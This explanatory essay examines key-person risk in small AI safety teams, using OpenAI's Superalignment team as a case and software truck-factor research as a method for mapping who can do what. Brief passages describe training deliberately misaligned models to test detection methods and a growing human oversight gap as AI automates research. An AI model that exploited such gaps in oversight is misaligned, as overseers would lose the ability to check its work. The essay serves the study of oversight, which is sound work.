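# Key-person risk and succession in small AI safety teams

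## What a safety team loses when a key person leaves

Until 2024, about 30 people at OpenAI worked on keeping future, far more capable AI systems safe. By late August of that year, about 16 remained, according to Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI governance researcher interviewed for *Exodus at OpenAI* (Goldman, 2024).

A *safety team* is a group within a company, government or nonprofit whose job is to study, test or limit the dangers of AI systems. In a small team, one member may be the only person who can run a particular test, or the only one whose objection would make a manager postpone a launch. Outsiders can easily count the fourteen departures from OpenAI, but it is much harder for them to see what the company could no longer do afterwards, which depends heavily on who left.

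Someone like that is a *key person*, meaning that their absence would leave an oversight function undone or done much worse. An oversight function is any single job in keeping AI safe, such as testing a new model for help with building weapons, or reviewing an experiment and deciding whether its reassuring result can be trusted. *Key-person risk* is the chance of losing a key person combined with the damage the loss would do. A chief scientist who will probably stay for years may pose a lot of risk if nobody else can stop a release, while a tester who is certain to leave next month poses little if three colleagues already share the work.

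Software engineers use the *bus factor* as a rough measure of part of this loss. It is the smallest number of people whose departure would leave a function with nobody able to perform it. It can also be calculated for a given share of a team's functions. Suppose a team of four has five functions. Only Ana can perform two of them, only Ben can perform a third, and anyone can perform the other two. The bus factor is one for each function that only Ana or only Ben can perform, and four for each function that anyone can perform. For at least half of all functions, it is two, because the team would have to lose both Ana and Ben before three of the five had nobody to perform them. The bus factor doesn't account for how likely Ana is to leave or how much harm would follow, so it is only one input to an estimate of key-person risk.

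### The four parts of oversight capacity

*Oversight capacity* is the ability to notice that an AI system or a piece of research is unsafe and to get something done about it. It takes knowledge and judgement to notice the problem, and working relationships and a mandate backed by resources to act on it.

Knowledge includes how the team built a test, which of its questions may have leaked into a model's training data, and what went wrong last time. Some of it is written down, and some is *tacit knowledge*, which a person uses but has not put into words and perhaps cannot. *Judgement* is the ability to reach sound conclusions when no written rule settles the matter, such as whether to trust a test result that looks a little too good. Relationships are ordinary working ones, such as knowing which engineer can pull the training logs at short notice and being someone that engineer is willing to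 help. A *mandate* is a person's or team's recognised authority to do a job, including access, a budget and the power to delay or stop something.

A team can lose any one of these and keep the rest. For example, a hypothetical team tests a company's models for dangerous chemistry advice before each release. Priya is its most experienced tester, Tom built the testing software, and the head of releases trusts them both.

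- Tom leaves. Priya still suspects this month's scores, and the head of releases will still wait for her, but nobody can work out how Tom's software picks its questions. The team has lost knowledge.
- Priya leaves instead, after writing down every procedure. Her successor runs each test correctly, sees that the model refused nearly every dangerous request, and approves it. Priya would have wondered why the refusals all used the same stock sentence, and would have tried the requests again in different words. The team has lost judgement.
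- Priya and Tom both stay, and the head of releases retires. The new head has never met either of them. Priya's warning goes to a shared inbox, where somebody opens it nine days after the launch. Here the missing part is a relationship.
- Everybody stays, and a reorganisation makes the team's verdict advisory. Priya finds the flaw, tells the right person on the right day, and the release goes ahead anyway, because the team no longer has its mandate.

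In the last case, a safety team loses some of its mandate though nobody leaves, so a headcount would show no change. Kokotajlo described something close to this at OpenAI. He told Goldman of a "chilling effect" on colleagues who tried to publish research on the risks of very capable AI, and said communications and lobbying staff had more and more influence over what was fit to publish. He said his worries about the company's changing culture began before November 2023, but the events of that month "sort of sealed the deal." The board fired the chief executive, Sam Altman, who soon returned, and three board members who focused on safety lost their seats. This is one former employee's account, and he admitted that he had no access to what went on behind the scenes. An OpenAI spokesperson responded that the company was proud of its safety record and believed in its scientific approach to risk.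 But if Kokotajlo was even roughly right, the safety staff had lost some of their mandate while most of them still worked there, and part of the loss happened on the board, outside any safety team.

When someone leaves, the remedy is *succession*, the transfer of their role to another person, including its knowledge, relationships and mandate. The person leaving cannot simply hand over their judgement, so the successor must already have good judgement or develop it.

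### Understaffing, and losing a whole team

Key-person risk is different from understaffing, though the two are easily confused. If ten people can each review any safety case and the company produces enough cases for fifteen, the team is understaffed and reviews run late, but the bus factor for reviewing is ten and no single resignation does much harm. A team of twenty with time to spare isn't understaffed, but if only one member can interpret measurements of a model's internal workings, the bus factor for that function is one. Five more hires would fix the first team's problem but would help the second only if at least one of them learned to interpret the measurements.

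The two problems make each other worse. A team that is always behind has no time to train a second person in anything, so each job tends to stay with whoever took it on first.

Losing a person also differs from losing a team. When one person leaves, the team usually keeps its mandate, colleagues remember much of what the person knew, and the successor has somebody to ask. When a company dissolves a team, the mandate may end even if some of the people stay. OpenAI dissolved its Superalignment team, which worked on controlling AI more capable than all humans combined, after its co-leader Jan Leike resigned in May 2024. Goldman reported that some of the remaining members moved to other teams where they could work on similar projects. OpenAI therefore still had their knowledge and judgement, but after such a move it is uncertain whether anyone still has the standing, budget and contacts to act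 on what they notice.

*Common-cause loss*, in which one event removes several holders of the same function, falls between a single resignation and the dissolution of a team. A reorganisation or a dispute with management can cause it. Kokotajlo said the 2024 departures were not coordinated, and that people were "individually giving up", but uncoordinated departures are not necessarily independent. If fourteen people each decide alone to leave because of the same change in the company, they can empty a function about as thoroughly as a mass resignation. A backup person therefore offers little protection if they share the key person's reasons for leaving.

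### How small the groups are

*AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025*, a post on the forum LessWrong, is the newest count of the whole field. It lists 604 full-time equivalents (full-time jobs, or part-time jobs that add up to them) doing technical AI safety work at 67 active organisations, an average of nine per organisation. Another 500 or so work on policy, governance and advocacy. Google DeepMind, listed at 30, and a few others of that size raise the technical average, so a typical organisation probably has fewer than nine.

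The author listed the known organisations, looked at each one's staff page, LinkedIn entries and published work, and then made what the author called an "intuitive guess". Readers soon noticed that one organisation appeared twice, with 10 people in one row and 40 in the other. One reader thought Google DeepMind's safety team had more than 40 members. The author also agreed that the approach could miss many company staff who work on safety only part of the time.

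Another reader noticed that the estimates for past years kept rising with each revision and inferred that the true current number might be 50 to 100% higher than the count, or between 900 and 1,200 technical people. That inference looks shaky, because the newer version assumes that each organisation always had its present size, while the older one assumed growth from a single person. This change alone raises the figures for earlier years. *Safety Research & Resources*, a wiki page, cites a much larger estimate by the careers organisation 80,000 Hours of "several thousand people" working on major AI risks. That figure is higher than 604 mostly because it includes researchers at the large laboratories and in universities.

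The narrow count is more useful for succession because a team that needs a new head of testing has to find someone with the right specialism, not just someone who sometimes thinks about AI risk. Nearly all of those specialists already work at one of the other 66 organisations, so filling the post often leaves another team with a vacancy. Growth in the field helps only slowly. The dataset fits a rise of 21% a year, which would bring the technical field to about 770 people by the end of 2026 if the trend held. One commenter compared that with staff growth at the big AI companies (OpenAI went from about 300 employees in 2021 to about 3,000) and guessed that the field building AI was growing by 30 to 40% a year.

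Kokotajlo's count of OpenAI's safety staff, which fell from 30 to 16, rests on less evidence. He relied on what he knew about his former colleagues four months after he had left. Goldman named ten of those who went, including cofounder John Schulman and chief scientist Ilya Sutskever. The count leaves out people who worked on the safety of existing products, and it is unclear how it treats researchers who changed teams. Even so, a count by someone who knew the people can be better evidence about a single team than a stranger's count from LinkedIn.

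### Why automated research raises the stakes

Every small profession depends on key people. In AI safety this dependence is growing, because AI systems do a rising share of AI research and somebody still has to judge the results.

Even the companies automating AI research disagree somewhat about how far the automation has gone. *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), the safety report Google published with a new model in October, found no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI research and development, but it found that some components of the work were becoming automated while humans remained involved. Faisal (2026) reported in *Google DeepMind Just Handed AI Agents the Keys to Its Own Compute* that by late November, AI agents at Google DeepMind, the company's AI laboratory, controlled part of the laboratory's computing budget and chose some of the experiments for the next Gemini model. The laboratory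 has not disclosed how large that part of the budget is.

Anthropic appears to be moving faster. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, sent a small team to study the company for 11 weeks. In its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the team estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice the earlier pace, and tentatively credited AI assistance with 80% of the speed-up. Lorica (2026) pointed out in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on the benchmark analysis, and drops to 1.4 when models from other laboratories are included. Anthropic wrote, in its filing to sell shares to the public, that it "may imminently meet" its own threshold for dramatically accelerated progress due to AI. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research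 right now*, read METR's evidence as showing that Anthropic had already crossed it.

Key-person risk depends less on the exact speed-up than on where people remain in the process. In August 2026 humans still selected the research goals, according to Axios' *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here* (2026), although Anthropic expected that its Claude models could soon automate nearly all AI research and engineering. People also still decide whether to believe the results. Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026), which draws on interviews with ten of the laboratory's own researchers and engineers, ranks the validation of AI-generated ideas as the biggest question that research agents raise for policymakers and funders. *AI in Science* (Codreanu, Imas and colleagues, 2026) surveyed more than 600 scientists about their use of AI, and they reported saving nearly seven hours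 a week but also a growing backlog of untested hypotheses and a substantial demand for checking AI output. These were scientists in general, not safety researchers, but there is no obvious reason why safety teams would not face the same problems.

Consider what this does to a bus factor. Suppose ten people once ran a line of safety experiments by hand. All ten saw the raw data every day, and any of them might have noticed that something looked off. Two people now supervise agents that do the same work. The output is as large as before, or larger, but the number of people in a position to notice has fallen from ten to two. Replacements become scarcer as well, if people acquire judgement mainly by doing the work themselves and fewer newcomers get the chance. (That last step is an argument from how people usually learn, not a measurement. And as long as humans remain involved in the work, as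 Google found in October, some of them are still getting practice.)

AI can also take over the checking where a result has a clear answer, and no key person is needed for that work. But much of METR's evidence of acceleration comes from such tasks, and judgement, as defined above, is for the cases that no written rule settles. If AI speeds up well-defined work most, the same few people will face more work that requires judgement. Someone must also decide whether to trust the AI that does the checking, itself a hard judgement. Specialists have not settled what the overall effect will be. CSET's *When AI Builds AI*, the record of an expert workshop held in July 2025 by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, describes some observers who expect humans to become less able to understand and control AI, and others who regard AI research assistants as a mundane extension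 of existing software tools.

*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) defines an "oversight gap" as the difference between the oversight that AI research needs and the oversight it gets. The paper proposes that companies track this gap, since ordinary capability benchmarks may not capture it. Faster research widens the gap by increasing the need for oversight, and a key person's departure widens it further by reducing the oversight the research gets.

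Outside evaluators face the same risk. Anthropic redacted more than half of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help rival developers. METR could disclose that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on them, but readers cannot fully retrace its reasoning. Outside Anthropic, the basis for the headline estimate is therefore known mainly to the few METR researchers who saw the unredacted material, and they can share only part of what they saw.

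## How OpenAI's Superalignment team came apart

OpenAI launched its Superalignment team in July 2023 with a four-year deadline and dissolved it ten months later. Many insiders have since described what happened, some of them in court. Their accounts conflict on when the team stopped being able to get things done and whether anyone's resignation contributed much to that, which are the questions that matter most for key-person risk.

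### The launch and the compute pledge

Alignment research tries to make AI systems do what people intend. A standard method in 2023 was to have people rate a model's answers and train the model on the ratings, which can't work once the answers are too hard for people to judge. *Introducing Superalignment*, OpenAI's announcement of July 5, 2023, gave the new team four years to solve the core technical problems of aligning superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than humans. A solution would count only if it convinced other machine learning and safety researchers. Ilya Sutskever, a cofounder of OpenAI and its chief scientist, led the team with Jan Leike, the head of alignment.

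The team planned to build an AI about as good at alignment research as a human, check that they could trust it, and then run it on a vast scale to solve the rest of the alignment problem. This required ways for AI to help people evaluate work they couldn't judge alone (*scalable oversight*). The team would also study whether a model trained on tasks people can check behaves well on tasks they can't (*generalisation*), and would automate the search for bad behaviour and for problems in a model's internal workings. To test all this, it would train misaligned models on purpose and see whether its checks caught them.

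In *Superalignment with Jan Leike*, Filan (2023) interviewed Leike three weeks after the launch. Leike said the team had about 20 people and would probably stay under a hundred, because most of its growth would come from AI rather than new staff. OpenAI was betting that it could turn *compute* (computing power) into alignment, so the team depended on compute more than most research groups do. Leike was fairly optimistic that the team could get more compute than the company had promised if it found good ways to use it.

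Leike posted at the time that most of OpenAI's previous alignment team had joined Superalignment (AIwire, *OpenAI Launches Alignment Initiative Aimed at Mitigating ‘Superintelligent’ AI*, 2023). But the work of making current models such as GPT-4 behave well had already spread to other teams, so OpenAI would keep it whatever happened to Superalignment. Leike told Filan that this work probably occupied more than a hundred people.

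OpenAI promised the effort "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years". Leike explained that "secured" covered everything OpenAI had plus everything it had on order. The wording didn't specify who would get the compute. OpenAI promised it to the problem of superintelligence alignment, called the team its chief bet, and said it expected many teams to contribute. The amount was also unclear. *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024) cited a person familiar with the team who said nobody ever told its members how the 20% would be calculated. It could have meant 20% in each of the four years, 5% a year, or 1 or 2% a year for three years and the bulk in the fourth.

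These readings imply very different amounts of compute. Suppose OpenAI had secured 100 units of capacity by July 2023. If the team had 20 units throughout, it would have used about 17 unit-years by mid-May 2024, ten months later. At 5 units a year it would have used about 4, and at 1 unit a year less than 1. On the slowest schedule, the company could give the team almost nothing in its first year and still say it was keeping its promise. Because the promise was a share of what OpenAI had secured by July 2023, it would also have shrunk relative to the company's total capacity as that grew. If capacity doubled every year, those 20 units would be only 1.25% of the total by July 2027.

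### Ten months

In December 2023 the team published a paper on getting a weaker model to control a stronger one. Leike had described the early experiments to Filan in July. Researchers took an existing set of problems and labeled the ones a small model got right "easy" and the rest "hard". They then tried to raise a large model's accuracy on the whole set. The small model stands in for human supervisors, so researchers can study the problem of supervising a more capable AI before AI surpasses humans. Kahn reported that the experiments succeeded but that, according to one source, a lack of compute held back the team's more ambitious ideas.

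By then the team had effectively lost one of its leaders. In the board fight of November 2023, Sutskever voted to fire Altman and told him the news. After the staff rebelled, Sutskever said he regretted his part, and he left the board once Altman was back. According to some reports, he was still co-leading Superalignment remotely. But Kahn's sources, who were familiar with the team's work and probably in a good position to know, said that after Thanksgiving he had no access to that work and no role in directing it.

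Kahn spoke to six such people, and all of them said OpenAI never gave the team close to 20% of the compute the company had secured by July 2023. The team's share came from the ordinary budget, which the company reassessed every quarter. Between budgets, researchers could ask for extra "flex" compute for new projects, but the sources said senior managers routinely turned down Superalignment's requests. They said Bob McGrew, the vice president of research, delivered the refusals, and Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, was among those who made the decisions. McGrew, Murati and OpenAI did not respond to Kahn.

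The sources were anonymous because they feared for their jobs or their shares, and Kahn printed no allocation figures. Six people agreeing is still good evidence that the team got far less than a fifth. It is weaker evidence that OpenAI broke its promise, because a schedule that left most of the compute for 2027 would have allowed a very lean first year. (If that was the schedule, though, it is odd that nobody told the team.)

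People were already leaving. William Saunders, who worked on Superalignment, resigned in February 2024 and declined to say why. Kokotajlo quit in April. Leopold Aschenbrenner, who contributed to the launch announcement, and Pavel Izmailov were also gone by mid-May.

Sutskever announced his departure on May 14, and by the next day Fortune (2024) was reporting that Leike was leaving too. On May 17, Leike explained his departure on X. He wrote that safety culture and processes had "taken a backseat to shiny products" and that his team had sometimes struggled for compute. He also said he had disagreed with OpenAI's leaders about the company's priorities for quite some time. Leike knew the team's situation first-hand, and he made the criticism under his own name when OpenAI's exit agreements discouraged it. But he was also a manager who had wanted more for his team, and he gave no figures.

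That same day, Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Dissolves Key Safety Team After Chief Scientist's Exit* (2024) reported that the company had effectively dissolved the team. Kahn reported that about 25 people remained on it, and that OpenAI told them it was moving them to other jobs within the company.

OpenAI described the change differently. Axios' *OpenAI's long-term safety team disbands* (2024) reported the company as saying that it had begun integrating the group more deeply across its research efforts "weeks ago". The timing matters a lot in judging whether the departures led to the change, but the only source for it is OpenAI, which was in a public quarrel at the time. Altman conceded Leike's point that OpenAI had "a lot more to do". He and Greg Brockman, the company's president, then wrote that OpenAI was willing to delay releases over safety concerns. They put more weight on testing models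 in development than on theoretical work about future ones.

Rosie Campbell, who worked on another OpenAI safety team, AGI Readiness, dates the end of Superalignment much later. ("AGI" is artificial general intelligence, roughly AI as capable as a person.) She testified in May 2026 in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. According to The Mendocino Voice (2026), she said she learned at the end of 2024 that the company would disband both teams. The May 2024 reports are better evidence for the date, because reporters wrote them that week and OpenAI confirmed the change. Campbell may have confused two events, or part of the team may have kept its name for some months.

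### A successor for twelve weeks

The remnant theory has some support, because The Decoder reported that John Schulman, an OpenAI cofounder, would replace Leike as head of Superalignment. The appointment was odd, since the company was breaking up the team, and in practice Schulman seems to have taken over alignment work more broadly.

John Schulman seemed a strong choice to take over, since he had been at OpenAI from its beginning and presumably had the standing with senior colleagues that Sutskever had lost. But Leike left so soon after Sutskever that there was little time for a handover, and it isn't publicly known whether there was one.

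Schulman left in early August, less than twelve weeks later, for Anthropic, where Leike already worked. He wrote in a note, quoted in Silicon Republic's *OpenAI co-founder John Schulman joins rival Anthropic* (2024), that he wanted to focus more on alignment and return to hands-on technical work, and that he was not leaving for lack of support. ARY News quoted another line, in which he was confident that his old teams would "continue to thrive without me". By February 2025 he had left Anthropic for a startup that Murati founded after leaving OpenAI, Fortune (2025) reported.

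Three weeks after Schulman left OpenAI, Kokotajlo said its safety staff had fallen from about 30 to about 16. His count covers more than Superalignment and he is its only source, but other numbers allow a rough check. Subtracting the four early leavers (Saunders, Kokotajlo, Aschenbrenner and Izmailov), then Sutskever and Leike, from 30 leaves 24, close to the 25 or so whom Kahn reported on the team in May. Goldman named eight more who left after that (Schulman, Collin Burns, Jeffrey Wu, Jan Hendrik Kirchner, Jonathan Uesato, Steven Bills, Yuri Burda and Todor Markov), which brings the count to 16.

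Some of this fit must be luck. Kokotajlo worked on governance and Schulman came from outside the team, so Kahn's and Kokotajlo's numbers covered slightly different people, and neither number accounts for new hires. But a badly wrong count would probably not fit so well. In its reply to Goldman, OpenAI welcomed "rigorous debate" about AI risk but gave no count of its own.

### What left, what stayed and what moved

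The four parts of OpenAI's oversight capacity did not fare equally.

Knowledge probably suffered least at first. OpenAI still had the team's code, its internal results and, for a while, about 25 people who remembered how they had got those results. The many people who worked on current models were on other teams, which weren't dissolved, and the published paper is available to everyone. The loss grew over the summer because seven researchers besides Schulman left, including Burns, who had led the generalisation work in 2023. A paper generally contains the experiments that worked, but the people who ran them also remember which ideas failed and why. An outsider can't tell how much of that anyone at OpenAI wrote down before the researchers left.

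Some of the team's research moved to Anthropic. The work on supervising a strong model with a weak one, known as weak-to-strong generalisation, started at OpenAI under Burns and led to the December 2023 paper. When Leike joined Anthropic at the end of May 2024, he said his new team would work on this, along with scalable oversight and automated alignment research (Fortune, 2024). He described the job as continuing "the superalignment mission". His post shows that the agenda moved to Anthropic but doesn't establish that OpenAI dropped it, since some of those who stayed were free to pursue similar projects.

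Automated alignment research, which was the centre of OpenAI's 2023 plan and part of Leike's plan at Anthropic, seems to have continued at both companies. In September 2026, *An Alien Mind* (Mowshowitz, 2026) paraphrased Jakub Pachocki, who succeeded Sutskever as OpenAI's chief scientist, as listing "automated alignment researchers" among the things towards which AI progress had been steered. It is unclear whether OpenAI's later work grew out of what the Superalignment team left behind or started again from the same fairly obvious idea, in which case the company lost some of the team's knowledge.

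Judgement is harder to trace. Leike told Filan in 2023 that alignment was "still so vague and confusing" and that experts disagreed about what to try next. In such a field, a leader is valuable largely for choosing which experiments deserve scarce compute and noticing when a good result doesn't mean much. If Kahn's sources are right, the team had been without Sutskever's judgement since November, so Leike was the only leader making these decisions for about six months. Leike then moved to Anthropic, and Schulman followed.

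Pachocki and the reassigned researchers stayed, and some of them may well have had judgement as good as that of the people who left. No public test shows how well anyone at OpenAI could evaluate an alignment result before or after May 2024, so any claim that the company's judgement collapsed or survived is a guess based on reputations.

The clearest loss was relationships within OpenAI. Kahn's sources said Sutskever was the only person on the team with enough political capital to argue successfully for its compute. Leike had the same job title but evidently less influence, since OpenAI kept refusing the team's requests for compute. Such relationships don't transfer to a new employer. Leike could build new ones at Anthropic, but he could no longer argue for more chips with OpenAI's executives.

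The reorganisation could also have created some relationships between safety researchers and other teams. Leike had said in 2023 that one reason to be at OpenAI was that his team could work closely with the others and find out whether its techniques helped with the next model. Researchers working alongside the people building that model might do this better than a separate team. Holmes, in *Why OpenAI’s Safety Reorg Might Actually Be a Good Idea*, took the case for the change seriously but granted that critics had good reason to be sceptical. According to Axios's summary of the industry debate, companies say safety work should happen throughout the organisation, while critics say that only a dedicated team gets resources and a place in decision-making. Both could be right here, since the researchers may have gained useful contacts among engineers while losing the people who could speak for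 them to executives.

The Superalignment team's mandate was narrower than its fame suggests. In the launch announcement, OpenAI gave the team a research problem, a deadline and a claim on compute. It did not give the team the power to hold back a product, and it left the safety of current models to other groups. The team therefore lost most of its mandate when the compute didn't arrive. When OpenAI later dissolved the team, it removed what was left, which was a separate group with its own leaders and a budget to argue over.

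OpenAI created a safety and security committee that same month to make recommendations on critical safety decisions, and in August it added Zico Kolter, a Carnegie Mellon professor who works on AI security, to its board. These gave other people a mandate to advise on safety. They didn't obviously replace a team whose job was to spend a large amount of compute on a problem the company would face years later. Campbell's testimony suggests how this could feel to the staff. Members of the disbanded teams could look for other jobs in the company, but she saw none that would let her focus on the work she wanted to do, and she left. (OpenAI later set up and disbanded another small group, which Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team* covered.)

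The team's deadline shows how a commitment can lapse without anyone deciding to drop it. Filan asked Leike what would happen if the team missed its target. "We have to tell the public," Leike answered, because the team was accountable for the goal. The four years end in July 2027, but the team that was going to report on the goal no longer exists, and both of its leaders work elsewhere. The pledge of compute runs to the same date, and outsiders can't tell how much of it, if any, went with the researchers to their new teams.

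### Whether the exits or the lost mandate came first

OpenAI could have kept a separate Superalignment team in May 2024, even after the team's two leaders quit. The team still had about 25 people, a few more than at its launch, and a company cofounder was ready to lead them. OpenAI announced the change within days of the resignations, which may have given it an occasion to break up the team and perhaps made that easier.

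OpenAI's account that the integration began weeks earlier makes the resignations an even less likely cause of the team's breakup. If that account is accurate, OpenAI started breaking up the team while Leike was still in charge. This makes the reorganisation look planned, as the company presumably wanted, but it would also have given Leike a fairly good reason to leave. If "weeks ago" was an exaggeration, the resignations could have played a bigger part.

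There is better evidence that a weakened mandate drove people out than that their departures weakened the mandate. Leike said he left because he disagreed with the leadership, and one of his complaints was a lack of compute. Kahn's six sources confirmed the shortage. Kokotajlo said he had lost trust in OpenAI's leaders and told Goldman that people focused on AGI safety were "increasingly marginalized". A Lawfare essay connected the departures to the failed attempt to remove Altman.

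Kahn's sources disagreed about when the trouble started. Five said access to compute got worse after the board fight in November 2023. One said the shortage had been there from the beginning. The timing affects how much of the damage can be attributed to the loss of one key person. If the five are right, Sutskever's standing had been protecting the team, and the team effectively lost its key person in November, six months before he resigned and before the loss appeared in any headcount. If the dissenter is right, Sutskever couldn't get the team its compute even while he had that standing, and the mandate was weak from the start. Both accounts could be partly true if a bad shortage got worse. Either way, the team was short of compute well before May 2024.

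Sutskever's exit fits the compute explanation only loosely, since his break with Altman began before the team's later troubles. The Star's *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof* (2026) reported his testimony, in the same trial as Campbell's, that Altman's conduct was "not conducive to any grand goal", including the creation of safe AGI. Yet when he left in 2024, he wrote that he was confident OpenAI would build AGI that was safe and beneficial (Fortune, 2024). Praise from someone leaving a company with restrictive exit agreements is weak evidence, so the testimony is probably closer to his view. But it concerns Altman, and doesn't show that Sutskever left because of how the company treated his team. The jury's verdict for OpenAI, reported in KTVU's *Federal jury verdict sides with OpenAI's Altman over Elon Musk* (2026), doesn't help much either, because the jury was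 deciding Musk's claims, not how much compute a research team got in 2023.

Schulman's departure is hard to explain by the mandate. He said explicitly that he had enough support. Perhaps he was being polite, but he also gave a believable reason of his own for leaving, and he changed jobs again six months later. Kokotajlo also admitted that he couldn't speak for everyone who had left.

OpenAI may also have decided that the danger was smaller than it had thought, though Altman and Brockman didn't offer this explanation when they had the chance. The Decoder's *OpenAI wipes out its super AI safety team* asked whether the company had overestimated the risk from AGI, and prominent researchers such as Andrew Ng and Yann LeCun thought the whole field overrated it. On that view, moving compute elsewhere was a sensible correction. But by September 2026, according to Mowshowitz's paraphrase, Pachocki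 was calling alignment the core problem of AI research, so if OpenAI did decide in 2024 that the problem was overblown, it has since reversed that view.

So a weak mandate explains Leike's departure well, Kokotajlo's in part, and Schulman's poorly. The company seems to have chosen to dissolve the team, and the resignations seem to have affected when it did so more than why. A few internal records could overturn this. Comparing OpenAI's quarterly compute allocations from July 2023 to May 2024 with the dates of the refused flex requests would show whether the team's access to compute fell after Sutskever lost his influence or had been poor all along. The earliest dated document about the integration would show whether the company began dissolving the team before the team's leaders decided to leave.

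## Mapping who can do what

Sutskever was reportedly the only person on OpenAI's Superalignment team who could win an argument about compute. By mapping who can do what, a team can look for dependencies like this before it loses anyone. Counting how many people can do each job is easy on a small team, but getting honest entries for the map is harder.

### Drawing the map

A team can start by listing its oversight functions as tasks that someone can complete, such as "run the chemistry tests on a new model and report the scores". "Evaluation expertise" is too vague to show who can do what. Next to each task, the team writes the name of everyone who could do it alone this week, which excludes people who would need the key person's help or would first have to learn the task. Names work better than job titles because one person may hold two titles.

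The team can then mark who has the access or permission each task requires. Running tests requires access to the unreleased model, and working with outside evaluators requires permission to share confidential results. Someone can cover a task only if they have both the skill and the required access or permission. Finally, the team can cross out one person at a time, then each pair, to see which tasks have nobody left.

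Here is the map for an invented team of six, A to F, as it stands now and after two improvements.

| Function | Now | E and F trained | E also named deputy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judging whether a test result can be trusted | A | A, E | A, E |
| Running dangerous-capability tests | B, C | B, C | B, C |
| Writing the launch safety report | A, D | A, D | A, D |
| Dealing with outside evaluators | D | D, F | D, F |
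| Stopping a launch | A | A | A, E |
| **Bus factor if any uncovered function is a failure** | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| **Bus factor if more than half must be uncovered** | 2 | 3 | 3 |

At present, losing A would leave nobody to judge test results or stop a launch, and losing D would leave nobody to deal with evaluators. So if any uncovered function counts as failure, the bus factor is 1. If failure means losing at least three of the five functions, no single departure would cause it. Losing both A and D would leave four functions uncovered, so the bus factor is 2. No other pair of the remaining 14 would leave more than two uncovered.

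E and F currently cover nothing on the list, so they are the obvious people to train. Once E can judge results and F can deal with evaluators, more than half of the functions would be left uncovered only if three people left: A, D and either E or F. But only A can stop a launch, so losing A would still leave that function uncovered. Training doesn't fix this, so somebody senior has to name E as A's deputy with the power to stop a launch. Every function then has two people.

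This arrangement is more fragile than one would expect from a bus factor of 2. Only A and E now cover judging results and stopping launches, so if a dispute with management drove them out, the team would lose the two functions that probably matter most. Making D the deputy would spread the risk, but D would have to rely on someone else's opinion of the test results.

The bus factor also depends on which functions are listed. Adding five routine ones that all six people can do, such as booking computing time, raises the bus factor for losing more than half of the functions from 2 to 6, even though the team's skills haven't changed. The bus factor for losing any function stays at 1. For a short list on which every function matters, it is safer to count any uncovered function as a failure.

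### Estimating the bus factor from code

Software researchers want the same number for thousands of projects they have never worked on. They can't ask everyone, so they infer who understands a program from who wrote it. Many of them call the result the *truck factor*. In *A Novel Approach for Estimating Truck Factors* (2016), Avelino, Passos and colleagues gave each developer a degree-of-authorship score for each file:

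$$DOA = 3.293 + 1.098\,FA + 0.164\,DL - 0.321\,\ln(1 + AC)$$

*FA* is 1 for the person who created the file and 0 for everyone else, *DL* is the number of changes the developer made to it, and *AC* is the number of changes other people made. A developer counts as an author if they score at least 3.293 and more than 75% of the highest score for that file. For example, if B created a file and changed it ten times while C changed it four times, B scores 5.51 and C scores 3.18, so only B is an author. If C had also made ten changes, B would score 5.26 and C 4.16, and both would be authors.

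The algorithm then removes whoever is an author of the most files, checks how many files still have an author, and repeats until fewer than half do. The truck factor is the number of people removed. This shortcut doesn't always find the smallest group. On the six-person map after E and F have trained, it would remove A, then D, and then reach a four-way tie. If it broke ties alphabetically, it would remove B and C next and return 4, although the right answer is 3. Checking every group is impractical for a project with thousands of developers, but a team of six has only 63 groups to check.

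Avelino and colleagues ran the algorithm on 133 popular projects on GitHub, a site where developers store and share code. The truck factor was 1 for 34% of the projects and 2 for another 31%. The Linux kernel had the highest, at 57. Thousands of installation recipes had inflated the result for Homebrew, which installs software on Macs. Its truck factor fell from 250 to 2 when the researchers excluded them.

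They also asked developers whether the algorithm had found their project's main developers. Of the 58 projects with a clear answer, developers on 49 agreed at least partly. Developers were much more divided on whether losing those people would put the project in trouble. Those on 30 projects agreed at least partly, while those on 27 disagreed, mostly because they thought others could take over.

Avelino, Constantinou and colleagues (2019), in *On the abandonment and survival of open source projects*, studied 1,932 popular projects, 57% of which had a truck factor of 1. In 315 of the 1,932 projects (16%), all the main developers had left, meaning that each had contributed no code for at least a year. Only 128 of the 315 (41%) survived by gaining new main developers. In 86% of those 128, only one new main developer took over, so most of the surviving projects probably still depended on one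 person.

Nourry, Kondo and colleagues (2024), in *Myth*, repeated the study on 36,464 projects, many of them much less popular. Almost 90% had lost all their main developers at least once, and only 27% of those recovered. The survivors tended to be older than the projects that died, whereas in the 2019 study they tended to be younger.

Neither survival rate applies directly to a safety team. Some of the dead projects had probably stopped being useful, and a company, unlike a volunteer project, can pay to replace people. On the other hand, about half of the rescuers who answered the 2019 survey had stepped in because they used the software themselves, and a safety team's internal tests have no outside users who could do the same.

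### What authorship misses

In the six-person team, suppose B wrote five of the ten files of test code, C wrote four and E wrote one. The authorship method would give a truck factor of 2 and name B and C as the key people. It would leave out A, who decides whether the results are believable and can stop a launch.

Jabrayilzade, Tüzün and colleagues (2022), in *Bus Factor In Practice*, describe the same problem in ordinary software teams, where a senior engineer may write little code but review everyone else's and know the project better than anyone. They cite an earlier study of 35 projects, in about a third of which some key people contributed in ways the code repository didn't record. So they added code reviews and meetings to the authorship formula and tried it on 13 projects at JetBrains, a software company. The new formula matched the engineers' own estimates only slightly better than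 the old one, which isn't very surprising, since attending meetings doesn't show that someone has good judgement.

Authorship also doesn't show who has the mandate to act. In the 2019 survey, 27 people who had taken over abandoned projects described the barriers they faced, and five named lack of access to the main repository. Some explained that the people who could have granted it were gone. They were able and willing to save the project but lacked permission. Anyone may legally copy open-source code and continue from the copy, but E has no such option if A is away and a dangerous model is about to launch.

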